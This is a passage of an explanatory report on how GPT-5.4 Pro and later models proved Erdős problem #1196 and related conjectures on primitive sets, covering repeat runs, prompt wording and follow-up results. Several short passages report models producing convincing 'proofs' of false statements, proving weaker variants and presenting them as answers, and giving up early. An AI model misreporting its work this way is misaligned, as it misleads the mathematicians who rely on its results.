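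It is also unclear how much of its earlier work the model could still access. GPT-5.4 Thinking cited OpenAI research reporting that follow-up questions can bring out reasoning a model never put into words, especially if the model still has access to its hidden text. The contributor was continuing someone else's conversation, and nothing shows that the hidden text came with it. If it didn't, GPT-5.4 Pro was in the same position as any other reader of the proof.

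### Was the model lucky?

Before seeing the summary, Tao suggested that the model was in some sense "lucky". He had been looking at alternatives to the von Mangoldt chain, in particular the chain that divides only by single primes. Barreto's exact weight for that chain is irregular at numbers with repeated prime factors, and the other variants people had tried had similar defects. Only the von Mangoldt chain seemed to have a smooth weight, so the model appeared to have picked the one approach that worked.

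Sawin replied that this was "not exactly luck", because the von Mangoldt chain has a distinctive property: a weight that depends only on a number's size can be preserved from one step to the next.

The chain that divides by single primes lacks this property. For example, 12 and 15 are about the same size, and halving 24 and 30 produces them. The von Mangoldt chain halves 24 with probability 0.218 and 30 with probability 0.204, and this small difference comes only from the sizes of 24 and 30. The single-prime chain also halves 30 with probability 0.204, but it halves 24 with probability 0.654, because 2 divides 24 three times. The mass that arrives at 12 therefore depends on its prime factors as well as its size.

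Sawin also pointed out that Barreto's weight was irregular only because he needed an explicit formula, and Tao agreed. Most large numbers have few small prime factors and hardly ever repeat a large one, so the two chains behave almost identically on them, and 1/(n log n) is nearly invariant for both. The error can be large at the exceptions. At a high power of 2, for example, the mass that arrives under the single-prime chain exceeds the target by about half. But such numbers are rare, and the excesses from x upwards add up to at most a constant times 1/log x. The flow version of the proof still works with an error of that size, so the model could also have proved the conjecture with the single-prime chain.

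That leaves the matter of how it came to choose the von Mangoldt function. Another contributor had tried to reconstruct the proof with GPT-5.4 Thinking and thought that the choice might have come from simplifying a formula. Suppose one gives each possible divisor q an unknown weight w(q) and lets the chain move from n to n/q with probability w(q)/C(n), where C(n) is the sum of w over all the divisors of n. If the mass at every number is 1/(n log n), the amount that arrives at n from nq is

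1/(nq log(nq)) × w(q)/C(nq).

C(nq) is awkward because it could depend on the prime factors of nq in a complicated way. The simplest remedy is to require C(nq) = log(nq), since that logarithm is already in the formula. GPT-5.4 Thinking strongly favored this choice because otherwise the sum "has no reason to simplify".

That choice completely determines the weights, because the weights of the divisors of n must add up to log n for every n. Taking n = 2 and n = 3 gives w(2) = log 2 and w(3) = log 3. Taking n = 4 gives w(2) + w(4) = log 4, so w(4) = log 2. Taking n = 6 gives w(2) + w(3) + w(6) = log 6, so w(6) = 0. Continuing in this way produces the von Mangoldt function.

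The contributor admitted that these reasons were rather ad hoc, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was working backwards from a proof it had been given. But the reconstruction shows that the path from a random chain to the von Mangoldt function can be short. A model that already had the general strategy needed one natural simplification, and it had 80 minutes to try it.

Sawin still suspected that luck played some part in the search itself. He thought models did not yet do well enough on similar problems for him to expect them always to find such an approach. The way to settle this was to run the model again.

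### Arb Research's ten runs

Tao had proposed that somebody run the model on #1196 several more times without internet access, announce the experiment beforehand and report every outcome. People were giving Erdős problems to thousands of instances of these models, and others rarely heard about the failures. He could find no coherent strategy in the summary, possibly because there was none and the model's success was "more of a numbers game". *Creative solution*, a report by the German technology news site heise, repeated his warning about "survivor bias".

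Arb Research sent him ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, made with a request not to search the internet. Eight produced proofs. In the other two, the model only rated the conjecture as plausible. Gavin Leech of Arb Research later supplied the running times, and a contributor to the discussion on Bloom's site posted them with the lengths of the answers:

| Run | Time | Length of answer in bytes | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
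| 1 | 65 min 11 s | 6,826 | No |
| 2 | 58 min 55 s | 5,477 | Yes |
| 3 | 57 min 4 s | 4,318 | Yes |
| 4 | 52 min 10 s | 4,502 | Yes |
| 5 | 53 min 23 s | 4,060 | Yes |
| 6 | 47 min 23 s | 4,920 | Yes |
| 7 | 67 min 27 s | 4,933 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 min 11 s | 8,780 | No |
| 9 | 37 min 36 s | 5,919 | Yes |
| 10 | 62 min 37 s | 5,279 | Yes |

The eight successful runs took about 55 minutes on average. Leech did not know why run 8 failed but thought it might have been a technical fault. If so, the model succeeded in eight of nine valid attempts. The two answers without a proof are the longest, perhaps because explaining partial progress takes more words than writing out a proof.

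Almost all the runs used a random chain with a good hitting probability, and many called this the "Lubell method". Several obtained the exact weight that Barreto and Sawin had found, which gives a slightly sharper result than the theorem Price's run had proved. But none of them highlighted the von Mangoldt chain. This is some reassurance that the model had respected the request not to search, which was only an instruction and not a technical barrier. By then the discussion on Bloom's site was full of the von Mangoldt chain, and a run that had found the page would probably have mentioned it. (The exact weight was on the same page, so the reassurance is limited.)

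Runs 4 and 7 built their chain from random clocks, a construction that was new to Tao. He and his co-authors later developed it into what Alexeev and colleagues call the zeta process, and they note that it was implicit in several of the Arb Research proofs. The construction also explains how a run could solve the problem without mentioning the von Mangoldt function.

In this construction, each prime p has an endless row of clocks that stop at random times. The chance that a clock for p is still running at time s is p^(−s), so clocks for large primes tend to stop sooner. At any time s greater than 1, the exponent of p is the number of running clocks that come before the first stopped one in its row. Multiplying these prime powers together gives a random whole number, which equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)n^s), where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. As clocks stop, the exponents can only fall,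 so each new number divides the one before it and the numbers form a divisibility chain.

Suppose the number is currently 12 = 2² × 3. Three clocks matter, two for the prime 2 and one for the prime 3. If the second clock for 2 stops first, the exponent of 2 falls to one and the number becomes 6. If the first clock for 2 stops first, the exponent falls to zero, because it counts only the clocks before the first stopped one, and the number becomes 3. If the clock for 3 stops first, the number becomes 4. Each clock for a prime p stops at rate log p, so the probabilities of moving to 6, 3 and 4 are in the ratio log 2 : log 2 : log 3, which gives 0.279, 0.279 and 0.442. The von Mangoldt chain has the same probabilities.

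One can also read off how often the process visits a number. While the number is n, the next change comes at the rate log n, so the probability of ever visiting n is the integral of

log n/(ζ(s)n^s)

over all s from 1 upwards. Only values of s very close to 1 matter when n is large, and there 1/ζ(s) is nearly s − 1. The integral is then about 1/(n log n), as the conjecture requires. This calculation uses the zeta function and some elementary probability but never mentions Λ.

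Tao notes that some of the Arb Research proofs used a slight variant of these clocks, which avoids jumping over sets but has a less regular weight. For large numbers, the variant behaves essentially the same way. So several runs had reached the von Mangoldt chain, or something very close to it, by another route, although its name did not appear. Tao concludes that there are several natural approaches to the problem and that it is quite tractable for anyone who takes one of them.

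### What ten runs can establish

For this problem, the ten further runs largely resolve Tao's worry. Eight of them succeeded, which would have been practically impossible if Price's success had been a one-in-thousands chance. With so few runs, the true success rate is still uncertain, and anything from about 44 to 97 per cent would fit the data.

One contributor took the variety of the proofs as a sign that the method was robust, and argued that a model is unlikely to find a new approach by chance because there are far too many wrong ones. That fits #1196 well, but repeated runs on another problem mostly failed. According to the blog Garry's List, which is not a strong source, the research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 eleven times on a problem that the mathematician Naskręcki had designed to defeat AI systems. One run succeeded, while the other ten each tried a slightly different approach and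 missed the crucial insight. To anyone who saw only the successful run, it would have looked much like Price's.

The choice of problem also remains a source of bias. Arb Research ran the model on #1196 because the problem had already been solved, so the rate of eight in ten can't be generalized to other open problems. It is not known whether the firm announced the experiment in advance, as Tao had asked, but it did share its failures as well as its successes.

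### Whether the wording mattered

The ten runs are much less informative about Price's prompt. Accounts of them mention only one instruction, the request not to search. If Arb Research otherwise used a plain prompt, the model solved the problem about 80 per cent of the time without Price's extra sentences, so adding them could have raised the success rate by at most about 20 percentage points. If the firm reused his prompt, the runs can't be used to measure its effect. No known experiment has varied Price's wording while keeping the model the same.

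Readers in pr337h4m's discussion mostly tried the prompt on other models. One reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had proved the conjecture in 17 minutes, with the same O(1/log x) error as Price's run. Another received an answer from a Pro model in 20 minutes but couldn't tell whether it was right. A third got an immediate answer with no visible thinking, and wondered whether ChatGPT had stored an earlier reply or passed the request to a different model. The attempt on the free plan failed, which suggests that the wording was not enough without a strong model. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post, more than a week after the solution had become public.

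*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. It proves that, for tasks with long proofs, a short prompt is very unlikely to make a language model solve what it otherwise cannot. A prompt can do so if it is about as long as the answer and includes the main techniques, but Price's 50-word prompt included none of them. The theorem may apply only loosely here, because the proofs of #1196 are quite short. It also leaves open whether wording affects how often a capable model succeeds.

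#### The ban on searching

Readers who credited the ban on searching reasonably feared that the model would have given up without it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of 12,151 open research problems with a test set of 200 in mathematics, reports that models tend to give up before making substantial progress. It proposes better software to keep the model working longer, rather than a different prompt.

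Other researchers have used nearly the same instruction as Price. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of how models do on randomly chosen conjectures, the model makes a first attempt with web search available, then a second with a prompt that bans searching and tells it not to "infer that it is unsolvable because it is labeled open". Price achieved something similar to this last instruction by not mentioning the label. The study doesn't show how much the ban helps, because the second attempt also starts from the notes of the first, and any improvement could come from those notes or the extra time.

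The evidence from #1196 doesn't show whether the ban on searching made a difference, because Price and Arb Research both included it. Testing this would require allowing searches in some runs, but a search would now find the solution.

#### The appeal to creativity

Price asked twice for something non-trivial, novel and creative. His own run is mild evidence that these words were not important. According to Tao's reading, the model returned after its detour to weights close to the old Mertens ones, despite the request for novelty. The Arb Research runs also relied mostly on a standard tool from combinatorics. The proofs were new because they applied that tool to this problem, and a model can try a familiar technique without being told to be creative.

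Sentences without mathematical content can change what a model writes. *Objects Without Morphisms* (2026) tested how Claude Opus 5 handles the hypotheses of mathematical statements, adding one sentence at a time to a bare prompt. With the bare prompt, the model supplied a needed hypothesis in 8 of 37 cases. Asking for every needed hypothesis raised this to 33, but the model then also kept hypotheses that it should have dropped. Telling the model that nobody would judge its style lowered the number to 0. These figures are rough because each case was run only once. They suggest that a phrase such as Price's "this is a test" could have had some effect, though helping a model find a proof is very different from changing how it states a theorem.

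*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra on 40 tasks in which a prover has to convince a verifier by exchanging messages. The prompts came in three versions. The "engineer" prompt gave only practical advice, such as to keep a record of the messages and leave enough time for the final answer. The "student" prompt named a general direction, and the "expert" prompt explained how the particular problem was built and how to solve it. Price's prompt is closest to the engineer version. Even after learning the general method, the model still struggled to carry out a complete proof.

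#### The request for a proof or disproof

The best evidence that a prompt's wording matters comes from tests that ask models to prove false statements. *BrokenMath* (2025) gave eleven models such statements, and GPT-5, the strongest of the eleven, produced a "proof" in 28.5 per cent of cases. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, in which a model gets full marks only if it makes clear that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it. Price asked for "a full unconditional proof or disproof", which avoided pushing the model towards one answer. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* likewise asks for a proof or an explicit counterexample.

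The precaution turned out to be unnecessary because the conjecture is true, and it may have slowed the model, which spent part of its run looking for counterexamples. But Price could not have known beforehand that the conjecture was true. If it had been false, asking only for a proof might have produced a convincing but incorrect one. His prompt did not invite the model to report failure, but the two unsuccessful Arb Research runs show that GPT-5.4 Pro could do so, at least with Arb Research's prompt.

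Specifying exactly what answer is required can also help. *Construction-Verification* (2026) compared three prompts on 20 Lean problems in optimisation and convex analysis. The models did best when told to construct an explicit solution and then verify it. When asked only for a proof, they often took the shortcut of showing that a solution exists without finding one. Price's words "full" and "unconditional" were similarly meant to specify the answer required.

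His request for an ordinary proof was probably a good choice too. In *FATE* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly on 43 per cent of hard algebra problems when it had to write only ordinary mathematics, but on 33 per cent when it also had to produce a Lean proof. Telling it to write the mathematics first did not help (32 per cent).

A direct test on #1196 would run GPT-5.4 Pro many times with Price's full prompt and many times with only the question and the search ban. If the full prompt succeeded 80 per cent of the time and the shorter one 50 per cent, it would take about 40 runs of each to detect the difference reliably. At 55 minutes a run, that is about 73 hours of computing, and smaller differences would take far longer to detect.

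## Further results and how much human help each needed

Within three weeks of Price's session, people and language models had used random divisibility chains to settle four more open problems and reprove two known theorems. All but one of these results are in the paper by Alexeev and colleagues. Tao writes in his post on the paper that the work ranged from autonomous AI queries to traditional pen and paper.

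| Result | Status before April 2026 | How the proof came about |
|---|---|---|
| #1217, on infinite divisibility chains | Open | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| The primes have the largest Erdős sum | Lichtman proved it in 2022 | People supplied the chain and two inequalities, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| 2 is "Erdős-strong" | Open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |
| Banks–Martin conjecture for odd primes | Open | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped |
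| Bound on the sum of 1/n over an interval | Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy proved it in 2004 | The paper reports no AI help |
| #858, on a weaker kind of primitive set | Open | Przemek Chojecki and several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro, over many exchanges |

The paper's brief disclosure of AI use covers every row but the last. It doesn't include the number of prompts or failed attempts, so "helped" could mean anything from one suggestion to most of an argument. As with #1196, the human authors wrote the final proofs.

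### Infinite divisibility chains

Problem #1217 concerns how long a divisibility chain a large set A must contain, where A no longer has to be primitive. The sum of 1/(a log a) over all numbers up to x grows like log log x, so the size of A can be measured by the share of log log x that its members up to x contribute. For the odd numbers, this share is one half. The theorem says that if the share is at least about some positive Δ for arbitrarily large x, then A contains an infinite divisibility chain with at least about Δ log log x members up to x, again for arbitrarily large x. Such a chain may be very sparse, since with Δ = 1/2, Δ log log x is still below 3 when x is 10^100.

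The proof runs the von Mangoldt chain upwards from 1. The chain visits each large n with probability close to 1/(n log n), so the average number of members of A that it visits up to x is close to their Erdős sum. For any single x, some path must visit at least this average number. But the best path for one x may be unrelated to the best path for a larger one, and there is no obvious way to join them.

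The proof therefore has to show that the average doesn't come from a few rare paths that visit very many members. A path that reaches n has visited at most as many earlier numbers as n has prime factors, and a typical n has only about log log n prime factors. This bounds the average square of the number of members visited, which guarantees that a single infinite path has a high count for infinitely many x.

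The solution posted for #1217 used a variant of the random clocks that appeared in several of Arb Research's runs on #1196. In the discussion on Bloom's site, Tao then showed that the simpler version of the clocks works too. This second autonomous success is less surprising than the first, because both proofs rely mainly on the same random process.

### Stopping the chain at the primes

GPT-5.4 Pro needed more help with the theorem that the primes have the largest Erdős sum. Humans supplied the random process and two inequalities. The first compares Λ(q)/q with powers of 2, and the second, which follows from the first, bounds the mass arriving at each number.

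The ordinary von Mangoldt chain doesn't work here because it can skip the primes. From 8 it moves to 4, 2 or 1 with probability 1/3 each, and the move to 1 skips the prime 2. This happens only at prime powers, since dividing a number with at least two different prime factors, such as 12, by a prime power always leaves something greater than 1. The modified chain stops when it reaches a prime, and any jump that would have skipped the prime goes to it instead. From 8 it moves to 4 with probability 1/3 and to 2 with probability 2/3, and from 9 it always moves to 3.

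The upward version of the process starts with a mass of 1/(p log p) on every prime p. Each number m sends to its multiple n the amount that the downward process would move from n to m if n held 1/(n log n). Every composite n then receives exactly 1/(n log n). With the original chain, a third of the mass for 8 would have had to come from 1. Each bit of mass passes through at most one member of a primitive set, so the sum for a primitive set is at most the total starting mass, which is the sum for the primes.

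This works only if no number has to send out more mass than it holds, and the redirected jumps make the primes send out more. At 2, the original chain requires at most 64.5 per cent of the available mass, and the redirected jumps add 16.4 per cent. For a larger prime p, they add roughly 1/(4p), which shrinks much faster than the spare mass as p grows.

Lichtman's original paper was 22 pages long, while the new argument takes about two, not counting the estimates it shares with #1196. However, the theorem is exact, so a small excess at a single prime would invalidate the proof. For #1196 and #1217, errors that become negligible for large numbers don't affect the result. That may be why the model could solve those two on its own but needed people to find the right inequality here.

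### The prime 2 and the odd primes

A prime p is Erdős-strong if, among primitive sets whose members all have p as their smallest prime factor, none has a larger Erdős sum than p alone. Lichtman had proved this for every odd prime but not for 2. The new theorem shows that 2 is also Erdős-strong, because the Erdős sum of any primitive set of even numbers is at most 1/(2 log 2), the term for 2 itself.

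To prove it, halve every member. The resulting numbers m still form a primitive set, and the claim becomes that the sum of 1/(m log(2m)) is at most 1/log 2, which is the term for m = 1. The original von Mangoldt chain is now good enough. All the mass starts at 1, where every downward path ends, so jumps do no damage. The condition on the mass that m sends out is

Σ Λ(q)/(q log(mq) log(2mq)) ≤ 1/log(2m).

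Replacing Λ(q)/q by log 2 on each power of 2 gives an upper bound, as before. For m = 1 this bound is 1/log 2 times

1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … = 1,

exactly the permitted amount. The same cancellation happens for every m. Alexeev formalised this theorem in Lean using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, along with two proofs that the primes have the largest sum.

The Banks–Martin conjecture is more general. Take the primitive sets whose members all have at least k prime factors, drawn from some fixed set of primes. Banks and Martin conjectured that the products of exactly k of those primes have the largest sum. This can fail if 2 is among the primes, because the sums for all whole numbers start rising again after k = 6. The corrected version allows only odd primes, and it is true for every k. (Tao's post has "at most k" prime factors where the paper has "at least k". The post's version fails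 already for k = 2 and the set {3}, whose sum is 0.303, while the sum for {9} is 0.051.)

For this theorem the process has to stop at numbers with exactly k prime factors, so it may remove only one prime at a time. It chooses p with probability proportional to

(number of times p divides n) × log p × p/(p − 2).

From 45 = 3 × 3 × 5, the modified chain divides by 3 with probability 0.71, compared with 0.58 without the factor p/(p − 2). By favouring small primes, this factor corrects the plain single-prime chain, which sends too much mass to numbers with many repeated small factors. The factor is undefined at p = 2, where the conjecture fails. Besides the help from GPT-5.5 Pro, ChatGPT ran numerical calculations that guided the proof of a key inequality.

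The corrected conjecture also implies #1196, though without a rate for the error. The proof groups the members of a primitive set by how many times 2 divides them. Dividing each member of a group by its power of 2, 2^j, leaves an odd primitive set, and the group's sum is at most 1/2^j times the sum for that odd set. Large numbers with few odd prime factors contribute very little, so one can assume that every member has at least k odd prime factors. By the theorem, each odd set has a sum no larger than that of the odd numbers with exactly k prime factors, which tends to 1/2 as k grows. The bound on the total therefore tends to (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) × 1/2 = 1.

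### Chojecki and problem #858

Chojecki considered #858 the cleanest application of the ideas from #1196, but wrote that he "couldn't make it in one prompt". His first note came from a long back-and-forth with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro.

The problem concerns sets of whole numbers up to N with a weaker restriction than primitivity. If the set contains both a and a larger number b = at, then t must have a prime factor no larger than a. The set may not contain both 3 and 15, because 15 = 3 × 5 and 5 is larger than 3, but it may contain both 5 and 15, because 3 is smaller than 5. Erdős asked how large the sum of 1/n over such a set can be. For primitive sets, the sum as a share of log N shrinks to zero as N grows. Chojecki and the model found that the maximum under the weaker restriction is about 0.6188 log N.

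Tao summarised the argument as a flow in which each number n sends an amount 1/n to a single smaller number. That smaller number is the largest product of the first few primes of n, listed in increasing order, that is less than the next prime in the list. For 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, the product 2 × 3 is too large because the next prime is 5, so 30 sends its flow to 2. The flow from one member of the set can never reach another. Numbers above roughly N^0.2804 send out more than they receive, while numbers below it receive more than they send out. The best set is therefore essentially the numbers above this threshold whose flow goes directly to a number below it.

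Checking took several rounds as well. A contributor ran the note through GPT-5.4 Thinking, which found minor problems and had trouble with its length. The contributor also told Chojecki that he was rushing his write-ups. Chojecki then produced shorter versions, and Aristotle formalised the argument with eight unproved steps, later reduced to two. One was a theorem of Mertens, but the contributor wanted a proof of the other. In *Erdős Problem #858*, Bloom credits the solution to Chojecki and GPT-5.4 Pro. In early June the problem's page marked it as solved, but without the Lean label that #1196 has.

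### The zeta process

The random clocks from Arb Research's runs led to the zeta process, the most open-ended of the new ideas. In this process, a random whole number drops from divisor to divisor as the time s increases. Tao had Google's Gemini search the literature for earlier versions. Richard Arratia, Andrew Barbour and others had studied the random number at a single value of s, but joining the numbers for all s into one divisibility chain was new.

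The random number has about 43 digits on average at s = 1.01 and about four at s = 1.1. As s rises from 1.01 to 1.1, the number drops a little more than twice on average, usually losing one prime each time. Cutting the number of digits to a tenth takes about log 10, or 2.3, drops, however long the number was. A number n should therefore have about log log n prime factors, which is a classical theorem of Hardy and Ramanujan.

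When a large random number drops, the share of its digits it loses is almost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Repeating such random cuts gives the known distribution of the relative sizes of a number's largest prime factors. Tao sketched proofs of this and related theorems in the discussion on Bloom's site. His proofs use the averages natural to the zeta process, and extending them to the ordinary density of whole numbers takes further work.

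Tao sees the zeta process as the beginnings of a "developmental anatomy of integers", in which mathematicians follow a number as it gains or loses primes over time instead of treating its factorisation as fixed. A primitive set then marks a stage that each number passes through at most once. This approach has so far given new proofs of old theorems, but it is uncertain whether it will lead to new theorems.

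### Where the method stops

The chain method sometimes gives a bound of the right size without the best constant. For the whole numbers from y/x to y, the sum of 1/n is about log x. Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy proved that a primitive set contributes at most a constant times log x/√(log log x) to this sum. The new proof is shorter, but its estimates don't specify the constant. For primitive sets of numbers up to N, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi found the best constant in 1967, which is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The new argument doesn't recover it.

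Problem #143 asks whether Erdős's 1935 theorem still holds for sets of real numbers in which no multiple of one member comes within 1 of another. It is a more serious obstacle because "nearly divides" does not carry over from one step to the next. Twice 10 is within 1 of 20.9, and twice 20.9 is 41.8, but no multiple of 10 is within 1 of 41.8. The set {10, 41.8} is therefore allowed, and a process that went from 41.8 to 20.9 to 10 would pass through both of its members. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, Youness Lamzouri and Lichtman have proved a weaker bound by a different method.

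Because the method covers all primitive sets at once, it is imprecise for studying a particular one. A contributor to Bloom's thread pointed out that Gorodetsky, Lichtman and Wong's estimate for numbers with exactly k prime factors is sharper than anything the chains give. Padhi (2026), in *Monotonicity of Erdős Sums*, likewise studied the sums for these numbers with generating functions instead of chains. The sums for all whole numbers keep rising from k = 6 onwards, while those for odd numbers fall at every step towards 1/2. The corrected Banks–Martin conjecture already implied that the odd sums never rise, and Padhi ruled out consecutive sums being equal. Lichtman guided that work, and Claude Opus 5 helped develop the proofs, write the code and draft the text. A late check found three errors in how the manuscript reported its computations, but none affected the conclusions.

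### Later work

The method extends to settings with a true divisibility order. Sawin found analogues for polynomials over finite fields, and Ofir Gorodetsky found them for permutations, where one permutation lies below another if deleting cycles from the second and relabelling gives the first.

Bogachev, Nuermaimaiti and Voss (2026), in *Exact Sampling of Almost Surely Finite Sequences of Independent Events*, cite the zeta process but don't use the chain argument. Their algorithm generates the random number for a given s together with its prime factors. Generating the number and then factoring it is impractical when s is close to 1, because the number is usually enormous.

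Tao wrote in May that he and his co-authors planned to explore further applications and formalise more of the theorems before submitting their paper to a journal. No journal version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

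## Single-prompt attempts on open problems since April 2026

After April, other people adapted Price's method. Some wrote much longer prompts. OpenAI mostly kept to a single prompt but gave a stronger model about 4,000 problems, and released the results in October. The research group Epoch AI measured how often models succeed on a fixed list of hard problems.

### From 50 words to 700

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem from the 1970s about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a loop of edges. The conjecture is that every graph has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice, provided that no edge is the only link between two parts of the graph, since no cycle can pass through such an edge. In a cube, the boundaries of the six square faces form such a collection, because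 every edge borders two faces.

OpenAI published its prompt in *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. It has about 700 words, including the problem, while Price's prompt had 50 words besides the problem.

| | Price, #1196 | OpenAI, cycle double cover |
|---|---|---|
| Does an answer exist? | Implied, by calling the task a test | The model should assume that a complete proof exists |
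| Answer wanted | Proof or disproof | Proof only |
| Partial results | Excluded by the word "full" | Excluded by a list, including special types of graph and reductions to other unproved conjectures |
| Web search | Banned | Allowed for background and standard theorems, banned for the conjecture itself |
| Organisation | One model | Up to 64 agents at once |
| Mathematical help | None | Definitions and a list of likely errors, but no method |

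Most of the prompt's extra length consists of instructions for managing the agents. OpenAI told the lead agent to begin with very different approaches and not to tell most of the other agents which approach was currently favoured. The lead agent was to mark an approach as blocked if it came to depend on an unproved lemma as hard as the conjecture itself. GPT-5.4 Pro had also moved between approaches in April, but without such instructions.

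OpenAI also had some agents try to refute every candidate proof and listed errors to look for, such as a loop that uses the same edge twice and so isn't a proper cycle, or a simplification of the graph that creates a forbidden edge. Whoever wrote that list knew where proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong. Price could not have written an equivalent list for primitive sets, so this prompt is weaker evidence than his of what someone without training can get from a model.

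Telling a model to assume that a proof exists is risky because models often "prove" false statements. The attacking agents provided some protection against this. OpenAI also gave inconsistent instructions in the prompt, asking in one place for the strongest partial result if no proof survived and telling the model in another never to return a partial result.

Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* gives much of the credit to encouragement, especially the instruction to spend at least eight hours on the problem before thinking of giving up. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour. Sixty-four agents can together do far more than eight hours' work in that time, and the instruction may still have kept them from giving up early. Runs without the instruction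 would be needed to tell whether it helped.

MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the necessary effort. He also suggested that a problem's reputation for difficulty can sustain itself, because experts and students then spend less time on it. He expects models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Tao had reached a similar view of #1196.

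Shouqiao Wang said OpenAI's prompt inspired the workflow he used with GPT-5.6 in July. In it, he set out the boundaries of the problem, listed weaker results for the model to avoid, and included searches for counterexamples. Listing the weaker results guards against the model proving something close to the question and presenting it as the answer. Google DeepMind's Aletheia had a related problem in December 2025, when a quarter of its graded responses were correct only for a reading Erdős had not intended. Price hardly needed this precaution because the statement of #1196 was already exact. Wang's searches for counterexamples restored an option that Price had included and OpenAI had dropped.

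The output can be much shorter than these prompts. A model prompted by a user named Korsky produced a one-page proof for Erdős problem #119, which concerns an infinite sequence of points on a circle of radius 1. M(n) is the largest possible product of the distances from a place on the circle to the first n points. If those n points are evenly spaced, M(n) is 2, but no sequence can stay evenly spaced as points are added. For example, if the first four points are at the right, left, top and bottom of the circle, in that order, M(1) through M(4) are 2, 2, 4 and 2.

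Erdős asked whether M(n) must be unbounded and whether it must exceed some fixed power n^c infinitely often. Wagner and Beck had answered yes to both by 1991, according to Google DeepMind's formal version of the problem. The remaining question was whether M(1) + … + M(n) exceeds n^(1+c) for all large n, which would make M large on average instead of just occasionally. That question still seemed to be open in January 2026, so the new proof presumably settles it. An expert can check a single page quickly, so a result like this takes other people much less time to check than most of what they now receive.

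### How often a single prompt is enough

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contain solutions to or progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

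This was close to Price's method, but on a scale he could not have attempted. Gavin Leech, who had supplied the running times for the ten repeat runs on #1196, analysed the release with two colleagues in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). They give an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, compared with 80 minutes for Price's run, and estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

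The success rate depends on what one counts. These figures follow from the percentages that Leech and his colleagues report:

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI posed all 500, the model succeeded on 18 per cent of them, twice its overall rate. So these problems were apparently no harder for it than the rest, which fits Sutherland's guess. But the ranking may favour fields that language models know well.

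OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, which people rarely do when they announce a single success. But it published only ten of the prompts, so outsiders can't see how much mathematical guidance the model received for most of the results.

A stricter test had begun a month earlier. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom respond to a complaint Tao made in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Bloom looked for the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems then open on his site, and his selection became 68 conjectures. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access or human guidance and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude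 Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, problem #1, but the attempt cost $405, which was over the limit, so it counted as a failure under the test's rules. It was able to exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, and Epoch AI was tracking the cost at about half the true rate. The problem dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 are the obvious example. With four numbers they give {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra showed that no fraction works.

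#### Why the rates differ

Bloom deliberately picked hard problems, but that probably isn't the main reason for the gap between 3 and 9 per cent. By 29 October, 17 of his 68 conjectures had solutions, according to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI's own attempts, including extra ones outside the rules, account for five. According to the page, OpenAI's October release solved many at once. If that release accounts for most of the other twelve, OpenAI's unreleased model solved at least a tenth of Bloom's list, which is no worse than it did on the 4,000.

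The remaining possible explanations are the model and the definition of success. The unreleased model was probably stronger than the version of GPT-6 Astra that Epoch AI tested. Epoch AI also gave no credit for partial results or for correct arguments written in ordinary mathematics rather than Lean. If an argument relies on a standard theorem missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove that theorem too, which sometimes takes more work than the argument itself. The budget probably explains less, because $300 is within the range that Leech and his colleagues estimate for an October result.

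Even with a Lean proof, it can be unclear whether a problem has been solved. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine formal statements belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Two of the seven remain open, because the agent had proved only some parts or a variant. The team's paper, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), reports that a much simpler agent later solved all nine, at a higher cost. The simpler agent was run only on problems the first agent had already solved, so its result has the same bias as the ten repeat runs on #1196.

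Epoch AI's extra attempts are useful for judging how much luck is involved. It ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly, often with larger budgets:

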